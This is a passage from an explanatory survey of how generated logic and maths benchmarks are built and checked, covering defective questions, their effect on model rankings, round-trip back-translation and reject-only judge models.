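Researchers generally expect a model to do better at turning a formal statement into prose than at the reverse. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *AIPROVER* when they needed ordinary-language versions of tens of thousands of theorems from libraries of machine-checked mathematics. They argue that a formal statement already includes every assumption, so the writer only has to put it into words. A textbook theorem may leave out that a set is nonempty, or use a symbol whose meaning depends on the chapter. Anyone who formalises it has to guess what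 is missing, with nothing to indicate when a guess is wrong.

To test the harder direction, Jana and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four attempts at formalising each of 771 advanced passages, without tools. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted at least one attempt for 89.4% of the passages, but only 23.1% had an accepted attempt that also stated the right theorem. For the easier direction, they cite earlier studies and give no error rate of their own, so it is unclear how much easier it is.

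Jana and colleagues expect errors in prose to be mostly omissions and drift. For example, the theorem that every nonempty finite set of numbers has a largest element becomes false if "nonempty" is omitted, because the empty set has no elements. Changing "has a largest element" to "has an upper bound" leaves the theorem true but weaker.

One proposed pipeline uses a judge model, which is meant to catch errors in model-written prose by comparing it with the formal version. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the prose, and CriticLeanGPT, a model trained to compare formal and informal mathematics, checks it. Claude revises the text until the judge accepts it, and people review anything that never passes. Using a different model as judge makes it less likely that both will overlook the same mistake.

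The argument is about faithfulness, however, and a complete formula can still produce an unclear sentence. Brunello and colleagues judged 51 of 100 GPT-4-written sentences from MALLS ambiguous, compared with 17.8% for FOLIO, whose premises people wrote, and about 8% for a set of exercises from a logic textbook. The 51% figure is probably too high an estimate for a current benchmark, because GPT-4 is an old model and the MALLS sentences have no surrounding story to settle their meaning.

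### Writing the text first

A builder can avoid rendering formulas as text by writing the question first and formalising it afterwards. *HyperLogic* does this because working out what a text means is part of the skill it is supposed to measure. A text made from a formula already has one intended translation, and a template can make that translation obvious.

A bad translation can then introduce an error into the answer key instead of the question. When Brunello and colleagues ran a solver on FOLIO's original formulas, its answer differed from the published one 18% of the time. Wrong formulas caused most of these differences, and some questions depended on background knowledge that the text left out.

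For HyperLogic, undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, and language models made them longer and harder. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then translated each finished text independently, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert, helped by another model, compared both translations with the text:

| Result of the review | Answers agreed at first | Answers differed at first |
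|---|---|---|
| Both translations right | 58.7% | 9.5% (same answer, written differently) |
| One translation wrong | – | 81.1% |
| Both translations wrong | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| Text ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

Even when two strong models gave the same answer, the reviewers found a problem in about four in ten cases. Two models can misread a sentence in the same way, so a builder who accepts every item they agree on will accept many bad ones.

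The reviewers looked for missing and invented rules by generating concrete situations. To find a missing rule, they took situations that the translation allowed and looked for a sentence in the text that forbade them. To find an invented rule, they removed one rule at a time and examined the situations that became possible. For example, if a translator assumed that Dr. Brown can have only one project, removing that rule allows situations in which Dr. Brown has two. If nothing in the text forbids this, the translator invented the rule. People find it easier to judge a concrete case than to decide whether a whole formula is right.

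All this work limits the size of the benchmark. The main set has 195 texts with 922 questions, and a harder set has another 100, whereas PuzzleClone produced more than 83,000 puzzles from its templates. The HyperLogic team warns that shared misreadings and overlooked ambiguities may remain even after the review.

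## What confusing questions do to test scores

A small number of defective questions can put the weaker of two models first. Call a question defective if the answer in the key is not the only defensible answer to the text, or is not defensible at all. Suppose that a share *d* of a benchmark's questions are defective. A model answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly. On the defective ones its answer matches the key in a share *b* of cases, which is not the same as being right. Its score is then

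*S* = (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*

Here are two models on a benchmark with 6% defective questions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on sound questions (*a*) | 98% | 96% |
| Matches the key on defective questions (*b*) | 20% | 60% |
| Points from sound questions | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Points from defective questions | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Score (*S*) | 93.3% | 93.8% |

Model 1 is better at the task but ranks second. This can easily happen if the defects are misplaced negations, because careful reading then loses marks, while guessing between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" matches the answer key about half the time.

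Model 1 scores 6.7 points below perfect, and the defective questions account for 4.8 of those points, or about 72% of its recorded errors. Someone reading these errors to learn what the model can't do would mostly find mistakes in the benchmark.

If *d* is the share of questions that are defective, the two models' ranking reverses when the better model's lead on sound questions is smaller than *d*/(1 − *d*) times its deficit on defective ones. Here that threshold is about 2.6 points and Model 1 leads by 2, so it ranks second overall.

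Knowing *d* is not enough to correct a score. Suppose we know only that Model 1 scored 93.3% and that 6% of the questions are defective. Its accuracy on the defective questions, *b*, could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its accuracy on the sound questions could be anywhere from 92.9% to 99.3%.

### Better models suffer more

The same 6% of defective questions matters little for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. If *b* stays at 20%, the figures are:

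| Correct on sound questions | Score | Share of recorded errors due to defective questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.0% | 15% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.3% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.2% | 100% |

A model that has reached the last row can raise its score only by matching the answer key on defective questions. Beyond that point, models score higher by sharing the benchmark builder's mistakes and conventions.

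Some generated benchmarks are already close to this point. The frontier models that scored 97% to 98% on 200 SATBench puzzles each made four to six errors, so two or three bad puzzles could account for half of a model's errors.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

In educational testing, a construct is the skill or knowledge a test is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from anything else. For example, if a maths exam uses long-winded English, a good mathematician who reads English slowly can score lower than a weaker one who reads it well.

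The score formula separates the two sources of difference. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − *d*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *d*(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

For the two models above, the first term is +1.9 points and the second is −2.4, so Model 1 ends up half a point behind. The second term, which is the construct-irrelevant part, disappears if both models match the key equally often on defective questions. Those questions then shrink the gap between the models slightly but don't change their ranking.

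### Writing flaws in multiple-choice tests

The value of *b* isn't known for real benchmarks, but researchers can compare models' results on well-written and badly written questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 19 rules that educators apply to exam questions. The rules include avoiding vague words such as "mostly", having only one right answer and putting numerical options in order. Judge models checked up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark against one rule at a time. The test answers came from ten other runs of commercial models.

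The models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Education researchers consider questions with two or more such flaws unacceptable in an exam. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks had questions of both kinds, and in all eleven, accuracy was 3 to 18 points lower on the badly written ones. The twelfth was HellaSwag, a commonsense test with model-written answer options, where every question in the sample broke at least two rules.

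Balepur and colleagues then removed the badly written questions and ranked the models again. For comparison, they also removed the same number of questions at random, averaging over 100 random draws. These are the results for the top four models, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | All questions | Without badly written questions | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
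| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |

Removing questions at random also raises the scores, presumably because it takes as many questions from each benchmark as removing the badly written ones does, and so changes the mix of benchmarks in the same way. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Removing the badly written questions raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini by more than 5 points each but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by only 3, so Claude fell from second place to fourth.

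Contamination gets more attention than writing, yet removing the questions that also appear online left the ranking of all ten models unchanged.

The study does not prove that bad writing caused the lower scores. Difficult material may be harder to put into a clear question, in which case the models would have scored lower on it anyway. Some of the rules also have little to do with clarity. Breaking the one that requires plausible wrong options, for example, should make a question easier. The judge models also make mistakes. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of labels, but answering "no flaw" every time would have achieved 74%.

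### Rewriting the same problems

Stronger evidence comes from changing the wording and testing the models again. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python programming problems with solutions and tests, and kept only problems whose solutions passed the tests. The tests serve as the answer key, but some checked for behavior that the problem description left out. For instance, a description might not specify whether a function should return "None" or −1 for an empty list. In a final step, GPT-4o therefore used the tests to reword each description to include such details.

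Accuracy rose by 5% to 15% for most models. In a set of 539 problems based on simple programming exercises, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 58.3% to 70.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55.3% to 64.8%. Results were mixed on a smaller set based on LeetCode, a website with practice problems for job interviews. o4-mini rose from 40.6% to 48.5% and overtook Claude, which fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. Some of this movement may be chance, since the set has only 163 problems.

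The score formula can be used to estimate the minimum share of problems that were defective. If the repaired problems are as easy as the others, repairing them all raises a score by *d*(*a* − *b*). On the larger set, o4-mini gained 11.9 points and ended at 70.1%. For that gain, *d* would have to be about 17% if the model had failed every defective problem before the repair, and higher if it had solved some of them.

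This assumes that the whole gain came from clearer wording, which is doubtful. A description that mentions empty lists specifies what the function should return for them, but it also reminds the programmer to consider them. A good programmer should do that without help, so the rewording probably made some problems easier as well as clearer.

Rewording can also introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues gave three models a list of the flaws in questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

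### Ambiguous questions and unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found no sign that a model's answers change most easily on ambiguous questions. They put long strings of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on each benchmark changed by at most 2.1 points, but its accuracy rose sharply on some individual questions and fell sharply on others.

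To measure ambiguity, they had three judge models look at each of the 1,690 questions and flag the ill-formed ones. The prompt allows two reasons for a flag:

- The question has more than one reasonable interpretation, and these lead to different answers.
- The question omits information needed to determine a single correct answer.

The first of these is almost the same as the definition of an unclear text used here. The prompt's example is a question that requests a covariance without specifying the sample or population version. Its example of the second is a question about how far a car travels when it accelerates uniformly from rest, with no acceleration or time given. The prompt also tells the judges to ignore minor imperfections in wording.

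| Flags | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.9% |
| one | 25.2% |
| two | 11.6% |
| three | 5.3% |

The estimated share of defective questions is 5% if all three judges have to agree that a question is defective, 17% if two are enough, and 42% if one is. When testing a strong model, a 5% defect rate is a nuisance, but a 42% rate makes the benchmark useless.

The number of flags on a question had almost no correlation with how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed or in which direction. The model's uncertainty predicted the size of the change somewhat better. Accuracy tended to change more on questions where its answers already varied without the extra text, with a correlation of 0.21.

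A possible explanation is that a model interprets an ambiguous question the same way every time. If it always takes "covariance" to mean the sample covariance, its answer stays the same, whether or not it matches the key. Repeating the test won't average out a mismatch, and a builder can't find ambiguous questions just by looking for answers that change between runs.

The flags are a rough measure, however. Many of the questions need expert knowledge, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not ask ordinary annotators, and a judge model may flag a question because it lacks that knowledge. Such flags would hide any real connection.

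### How far to trust a ranking

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) offer a formula for how likely a ranking is to be right when some questions are defective. Their system, BenchMaker (unrelated to BenchMarker), has a language model write multiple-choice questions and work out the answers itself. When they checked 80 of its questions by hand, three had the wrong answer in the key and three had no correct option.

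Their starting point is the same as the score formula above, with one added assumption: both models match the key equally often on defective questions. The observed gap between the models is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − *d*. If model A scores *A*, model B scores a lower *B*, and the benchmark has *N* questions, they calculate

*z* = (*A* − *B*)√*N* / √(*A*(1 − *A*) + *B*(1 − *B*))

The probability that A really is the better model is Φ(*z*), from the standard normal distribution. (The paper prints this as 1 − Φ(*z*), which is the probability of the opposite ranking.) For scores of 90% and 88% on 1,000 questions, *z* is 1.43 and the probability is about 92%.

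The formula does not include the share of defective questions, because correcting for it would enlarge the gap and the uncertainty by the same factor. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a certain amount of noise does not affect the significance of a ranking, as long as there is no bias. But defects do shrink the measured gap that the formula uses. With 6% of questions defective, a true gap of 2 points shows up as 1.88, and establishing it with the same confidence takes roughly 13% more questions.

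The formula also assumes that the difference between the scores follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when both models make few errors. It treats the two models' results as independent, although both answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Assuming independence usually makes the formula overestimate the uncertainty in the difference.

The assumption of equal agreement on defective questions is much riskier. In the example at the start of this section, the models match the key on 20% and 60% of the defective questions, and the weaker model comes out ahead by about half a point. The formula then gives these probabilities that the weaker model is better:

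| Questions | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Generating more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Before using the formula, a builder should check a sample of defective questions to see whether the models match the answer key equally often on them.

### Hard questions and bad questions

A benchmark's scores can be low because its questions are flawed, not only because they are difficult. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, with extra wrong options written by language models. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the judge models also found supposedly wrong options that were in fact correct, and the rate of this flaw rose from 10% on MMLU to 22% on MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain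 particles. The answer in the key is "zero", and one of the added options is "does not change". A model that picks the added option loses the mark even though its answer is correct. Part of the 25-point drop on mystery stories may have a similar cause.

When Yuan and colleagues added two checks to their generator of maths questions, a judge model's rating of the questions' correctness and clarity rose from 0.62 to 1.02, on a scale where a human-written benchmark gets 1. The error rate on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 63% to 52%. They suspect that errors in the earlier answer key had made the questions look harder than they were. The checks may also have steered the generator towards easier questions, which it could verify more reliably.

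Better methods could recover the lost difficulty. Showing the generator its hardest questions so far and suggesting ways to make new ones harder raised the error rate to 77% and lowered the rating only to 0.93.

A well-made question can also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about quantities. Sixteen language researchers judged whether questions and edited passages from both sources met the original writing guidelines. They rated the generated material as valid more often than the human-written material in four of six categories, including CondaQA questions (64.5% versus 58.1%).

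Gill and colleagues then asked three people to answer each generated question and removed any on which no two agreed, so ambiguity should have played little part. All the models they tested scored higher on the generated version of DROP than on the original, and most also scored higher on the generated CondaQA. Models also ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA. The researchers who inspected the material could not have seen this, because a question can follow every guideline and still be easy for models.

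Validity and difficulty therefore need to be measured separately. A well-worded test can still be easy, and a low average score is weak evidence of difficulty until somebody has checked the questions that models fail.

### Real users are unclear too

If a test contains badly worded questions and its builders don't know which ones, a low score could mean that a model reasons badly or that it copes badly with poor wording, and nobody can tell which. Balepur and colleagues argue that builders who want a test to cover messy input should add the mess systematically and know which questions contain it, ideally in a separate task. They are responding to the argument that flawed questions need no repair because real users also write badly.

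Coping with ambiguity is a skill worth testing, but the answer key has to give credit for it. If a user asks for the covariance of three pairs of numbers without further detail, a model might reply "2, or about 1.33 if these pairs are the whole population". That is more helpful than either number alone, but a program that looks for a single number may mark it wrong. Asking the user which version they want would get no credit. A fair test would accept both numbers when the model states its assumption, as well as a sensible question back to the user.

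This defence of bad wording doesn't work for text that clearly states the wrong problem, such as the condition about Dr. Brown with the misplaced "not". Skill at dealing with unclear users doesn't help a model find the intended answer there, because the sentence is clear.

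## Translating the text back into symbols as a check

A sentence with a misplaced "not" can be perfectly clear, so a builder can find the error only by comparing the sentence with its formula. Programs can't compare a sentence with a formula, but they can compare two formulas exactly. A round-trip check therefore turns the text back into symbols:

1. A renderer writes the text *t* from the original formula *F*.
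2. A reader, usually a language model, translates *t* into a new formula *F′*. The reader also gets the list of what each symbol stands for, such as A for "Alice performs jazz", so that both formulas use the same symbols.
3. A program compares *F′* with *F*. If they differ, the builder discards the question.

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop to test models rather than questions. A program generates formulas, and a model puts each one into words. The same model, with no record of the first step, then turns the words back into a formula, and a theorem prover checks whether it is equivalent to the original.

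The reader must not see *F*, or it may write down what it expects instead of what the text states. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for translation in the opposite direction. One model described formal statements in English, and a second compared each description with the statement's intended meaning. When the first model could also see the intended meaning, the system's detection rate for faulty statements was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower.

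### Comparing the formulas

The weakest comparison asks only whether *F* and *F′* have the same answer. Take three of the conditions from the musicians puzzle:

- Carol performs rock.
- If Bob performs jazz, Alice performs jazz.
- If Carol performs rock, Bob performs jazz.

Without the fourth condition, that Alice does not perform jazz, the puzzle has exactly one solution. Now suppose the renderer writes the last condition as "If Carol does not perform rock, Bob performs jazz". The text then has three solutions:

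| Carol performs rock | Bob performs jazz | Alice performs jazz | Original formula | Misworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | solution | solution |
| yes | no | yes | no solution | solution |
| yes | no | no | no solution | solution |

Both versions are satisfiable, so the question passes. But a model that reads the text correctly may answer that Carol performs rock and nobody performs jazz, which breaks the original formula. This does no harm if the answer key contains only "satisfiable", but SATBench also asks for a solution and scores it separately against the original clauses.

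A stronger comparison tests whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. A solver searches for an assignment that makes one formula true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Here the solver would return the second or third row of the table, which would help the builder find the faulty sentence. The search is usually fast. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) compared formulas for rules from Texas law this way, and the solver Z3 settled every case in less than a second.

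For impossible puzzles, though, testing whole formulas for equivalence is no better than comparing answers, because all unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent. The builder has to use the solver to check whether each sentence's new formula is equivalent to the clause the sentence came from. This is the strictest of the three comparisons, and it also rejects texts that misstate a clause without changing the answer.

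Comparing the clauses as strings of symbols would be too strict, since "B or not C" means the same as "not C or B". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also compares clause by clause, partly because models sometimes leave part of a sentence untranslated.

### SATBench's checks

Wei and colleagues compare only the answers. Their 2,100 puzzles average 20.6 clauses, 36 variables and 555 words. A language model such as GPT-4o writes a story and a list that links the symbols to it, and then turns each clause into a condition. Two automatic checks follow:

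- GPT-4o compares the conditions with the formula and looks for anything added, missing or mistranslated.
- A language model translates the conditions back into a formula, and a solver works out whether the new formula is satisfiable. The result must match the original's.

Wei and colleagues drop any puzzle that fails either check. The first check would catch the misworded three-condition puzzle above only if GPT-4o detected the mistake, and the second would pass it. The error about Dr. Brown's projects is in the finished dataset, so it evidently passed both checks.

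The second check also can't detect constraints suggested by the story. The model that translates the conditions back works from the conditions and the list of symbols. The list specifies who or what each symbol refers to, which a model taking the test has to work out from the text.

Wei and colleagues then checked 100 examples by hand. The story and the list of symbols were right in all of them, and the translation of clauses into conditions was right 97% of the time. It is unclear from the paper whether the 97% refers to puzzles or to individual clauses, which makes a large difference.

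If 97% of clauses are right and errors are independent, the chance that every clause is right in a puzzle of average length (20.6 clauses) is 0.97^20.6, or about 53%. Almost half the puzzles would have at least one misstated condition. For a puzzle with 50 clauses, the chance of a fully correct text would be 22%.

If 97% of puzzles are right, only about one clause in 680 is wrong. The 97% more naturally refers to puzzles, because Wei and colleagues give all their percentages for the same 100 examples. But three bad puzzles in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, or roughly 13 to 180 puzzles in the whole set.

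The paper's model scores date from May 2025 and are now outdated. The more recent scores of 97% to 98% on a sample of the puzzles suggest that the labels are nearly always right for the text. They don't show that the conditions are translated correctly, because an error that doesn't change whether the puzzle is satisfiable affects neither the score nor the solver check.

Other benchmarks use a solver but don't test the text. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 900 reasoning problems from formulas. Their filter uses the theorem prover Prover9 to confirm that each step of the intended proofs is valid and that the premises don't contradict each other. But Prover9 works on the formulas behind the story, and the filter doesn't translate the story back into formulas, so a mistake in the prose would not change any of the results.

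### Cheaper comparisons

When a model paraphrases an existing question, a program can check part of the meaning without translating the text back into symbols. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword school maths problems in 11 languages. A program then checked that each paraphrase contained the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times. If a paraphrase failed, the model tried again.

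This catches a lost or altered number at almost no cost, but it misses errors such as these:

| Original | Paraphrase with the same numbers |
|---|---|
| Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 5. | Alice has 5 apples and Bob has 3. |
| Bob has 3 more apples than Alice. | Bob has 3 times as many apples as Alice. |
| Alice sold at least 5 apples. | Alice sold at most 5 apples. |

Matching the numbers can also reject a good paraphrase that replaces "12 eggs" with "a dozen eggs". It is of very little use for a logic puzzle, where the important words are "not", "or" and "if".

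Liu and colleagues also had Gemini solve each problem before and after rewording. The answers agreed in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems. Some disagreements may be ordinary solving mistakes, since Gemini answered each version only once. Agreement doesn't prove that the rewording kept the meaning either, because Gemini also did the rewording. If it dropped a condition that it would have ignored when solving, its answer would stay the same.

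Another low-effort method compares two English texts. *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a data-analysis program. To check the program, the system describes it in English and scores how similar the description is to the request. In the paper's example, a user wants to know the average spending of customers whose food purchases exceeded $1,000 in the previous month. According to the description, the program selects those customers and then computes "their average spending".

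The two texts match well, but neither makes clear whether the program averages all of the customers' spending or only what they spent on food. Translating into symbols is better here because the reader has to choose one to write the formula. Similarity scores are also weak for logic puzzles, since two sentences that differ only by a "not" share nearly all their words.

### When two errors cancel

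Even the strictest comparison depends on the reader's translation, which nobody has verified. Suppose a model turns "not C or B" into "If Carol does not perform rock, Bob performs jazz", without removing the "not" as it should. A reader that makes the same mistake in reverse replaces "if" with "or", leaves the "not" in place, and gets "not C or B". This formula is identical to the original, so the incorrect sentence passes every comparison.

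Karia and colleagues argue that a wrong text rarely passes this check. For one to pass, they say, the model must word the formula wrongly and then misread its own text, and the misreading must happen to restore the original meaning. They multiply the three probabilities. If the first two are 5% each and the third is 10%, one text in 4,000 is wrong and still passes. They add that repeating the loop makes the probability even smaller.

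Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if a mistake in writing doesn't make the matching mistake in reading more likely. But Karia and colleagues use the same model for both steps. If the same habit of the model causes both mistakes, nearly every wrong text could pass. In the example, up to one text in 20 would be wrong and still pass, instead of one in 4,000. Repeating the loop wouldn't help, because the habit would have the same effect each time.

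The calculation also leaves out ambiguity, which can cause problems even when neither model makes a mistake. If the formula is "A or B", the writer model may produce "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz", and the reader model may interpret "or" as inclusive. The formulas then match, but a person who reads the sentence as exclusive gets a different puzzle. A passed check therefore shows that the reader model recovered the original formula, but not that the text is clear.

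Checking that one model can correctly interpret another's text is not enough, even though models will be taking the test, because models can interpret the same wording differently. A filter that keeps only the texts one model interprets as intended may favour that model and its close relatives, and the resulting benchmark could then rank them too high.

This problem is older in machine translation. According to a review in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), early researchers found that a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back into English perfectly. Later work found that round-trip scores reflected human ratings well when comparing whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. This is a problem for a filter, which has to judge one question at a time. In a study with 52 people, using back-translation to check their work made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

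In *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026), which describes translating a mathematical result into a formal language, the author considers it unlikely that two translation errors would cancel. But the project had other safeguards. Models from two companies approved every translation, and one of the models spent 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the formal versions of results cited from the literature.

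### How much a result is worth

Amrollahi and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable the check is, although they start from a text instead of a formula. They had a model formalise 227 traffic and wildlife rules, translate each formula back into English, and formalise the English again. Z3 then compared the two formulas. One of the researchers judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing Z3's results:

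| Result of the check | Formulas judged | Fully faithful | Slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The sample is tiny and had only one judge, but it suggests that most failures are false alarms. The first formula may be fine and a later translation wrong. Similarly, in a generated benchmark, the text may be fine and the reader may have made a mistake.

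This check wrongly rejects long puzzles more often than short ones, because the reader has more clauses to mistranslate. If the reader mistranslates one clause in a hundred and the builder compares every clause, about 5% of correctly worded puzzles with five clauses will fail, compared with 39% of those with 50. This can be a problem even for a builder who can generate unlimited questions, because the filter would remove many of the hardest ones and make the benchmark easier.

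Trying again recovers some of these items. When Amrollahi and colleagues had a model diagnose and repair failures, the number of passes rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, counting most rules twice because two models processed them. The extra passes did not appear to be of lower quality, even though more attempts give errors more chances to cancel. A separate language model compared the original rules with their back-translations and flagged 15% of the passing rules as contradictory or unrelated both before and after the repairs. This model was small and not made for legal text, so the 15% means little on its own, but a large drop in quality would probably have shown up.

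Planted errors give a better idea of how many defects escape. Amster and colleagues cite Clover, an earlier system that checked descriptions of short programs by regenerating each description from the program's formal specification. It accepted all 60 correct examples but, with a single attempt, rejected only 40% to 70% of the faulty ones, depending on the type of error. Clover used GPT-4, and a current model would probably do better.

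### Changing the reader

The most obvious remedy is a reader that doesn't share the writer's habits. For text made from a template, the reader can be a program that reverses the sentence pattern, as with Es-sebbani and colleagues' 2-SAT puzzles. The program makes no random slips, but it can reverse a wrong template as easily as a right one, so it finds mistakes in the code that fills the slots but not in the template's English.

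If a model wrote the text, the builder can choose a model from another company to read it. In one of Amster and colleagues' experiments, using the same model to write and compare the descriptions changed the results by at most 1.1 points. This doesn't show that the choice hardly matters, because most of the errors in that test came from fixed editing rules, not from a habit that the models might share.

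Models from different companies share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. These results come from older models answering test questions, but the two translators used for HyperLogic also sometimes agreed on an answer when both had mistranslated the text. A second company's model is still worth using because it can catch errors specific to the first.

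If several readers translate the text back, the builder also has to decide how many must recover the original formula. Requiring only one to do so tests roughly whether the text is faithful, meaning that the original formula is among its reasonable readings. Requiring all of them to do so also tests whether the text is clear. For example, if the original formula has an inclusive "or" and readers disagree about whether "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz" is inclusive or exclusive, the text passes when one correct reading is enough but fails when all must be correct.

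The strict rule rejects more good questions. If five readers each translate a sound text correctly 95% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will fail on 23% of sound texts. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses the lenient rule. When none of the tested models recovers an equivalent formula, it flags the text for a person to inspect rather than assuming it is wrong. Neither rule helps when all the readers share a convention that the intended audience doesn't.

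Clark and Katz use a fixed grammar of English, rather than a language model, to derive the possible meanings of a sentence. Their system then tests whether a proposed formula is equivalent to at least one of them, and abstains if the result is inconclusive. The writer's habits don't affect the grammar, so they can't cause it to repeat the writer's mistake. A builder could also check for ambiguity by testing whether all the meanings lead to the same answer. But the grammar can't determine which meanings a person would consider reasonable in context, and it can't handle some sentences.

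### Why somebody outside has to check

With all these remedies, the builder needs a correct formula for the text to check whether a reader has translated it correctly, but a builder who had that formula wouldn't need the reader. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem circular when it arises in translating requirements into formal specifications.

Even when a question is generated from a formula with a proven answer, the check still has to establish that the formula matches the question in the text, and not just the one the builder meant to ask. A third model could check the reader, but then somebody would have to check the third model. The pipeline can produce evidence that a text is faithful and clear, but it can't certify this, because faithfulness and clarity depend on how competent people outside the pipeline would read the text.

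Those people don't have to read formulas or know logic, because when a check fails, the solver's counterexample gives them a concrete case to judge. For the misworded condition about Carol and Bob, the builder could ask, "Carol performs rock and Bob does not perform jazz. Does this break the condition?" The original clause requires the answer "yes", but anyone who reads the misworded sentence carefully will answer "no". Amster and colleagues mention a tool, ARTEMIS, that shows distinguishing examples of this kind to its users.

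Errors that cancel out pass the check without producing a counterexample, so people have to read some of the texts that passed as well as the failures. They have to read each text before they see the formula, or they too may read into it what they expect to find. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) deals with rules about who may access which data. Five simple checks and a back-translation flag suspicious rules, and a person reviews those before the policy takes effect. A misreading that raises no flag can still get through.

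## Judge models and simple rules that can only reject

A builder can also ask a language model whether a question is well worded. Such a judge model makes mistakes, but they do less damage if it is a reject-only filter, meaning that it can discard questions but not change their labels. The solver alone sets the label, even when the judge's answer to the puzzle is different.

### What a judge's mistake can do

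Suppose a builder has 1,000 puzzles whose labels are all correct for their formulas, but 60 of the texts are defective. A reject-only judge can make two kinds of mistake, neither of which adds a wrong answer to the key. It can discard a sound puzzle (a false rejection), so the builder has to generate another, or it can keep a defective one (a false acceptance), which leaves the defect in place.

Now suppose the judge may also correct labels, so it solves every puzzle and replaces the label whenever its own answer differs. If it solves 95% of the 940 sound puzzles correctly, it gives the other 47 a wrong label. That is almost as many new defects as the 60 it was supposed to deal with, and they will mostly be in the hardest puzzles.

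Some pipelines have no solver, so a model has to decide what is correct. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had one model write questions about Canadian law, a second answer them, and a third judge whether the answers were sound. If the third model misses a legal error, the dataset contains a wrong answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a check of existing labels in which three models each worked out the label and the majority decided. This works only if the models can solve the problems, which is a poor assumption for a benchmark meant to be hard for them.

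*RAISE* (2026), a paper on training models to write rules for who may access which data, checks the formal policies separately from the English requirements. A symbolic checker tests the policies against their specifications. A judge model then reads a sample of the requirements and looks for rules that the text omits or adds, and people review some of the same cases.

A reject-only judge can still distort a benchmark by what it discards. If it solves each puzzle and rejects any where its answer differs from the label, it throws out the 47 sound puzzles that it can't solve. Every label is still correct, but the benchmark is now easier for that judge and probably for similar models. The judge should therefore assess the wording without comparing its own answer with the label.

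### What to show the judge

A judge that sees only the text can check whether it is clear. It could get a prompt like this:

> Below is a logic puzzle. Decide whether it is worded clearly enough for a test. The conditions may contradict each other, which is not a fault.
>
> 1. Quote each phrase that a careful reader could reasonably take in two ways, and write out both meanings.
> 2. Could the choice of meaning change the answer to the puzzle? Answer yes, no or unsure.
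> 3. Does the text leave out anything a reader needs? Answer yes, no or unsure.
>
> Ignore clumsy style. Do not report an answer to the puzzle.

A program then rejects the puzzle unless the judge answers "no" to both the second and the third question.

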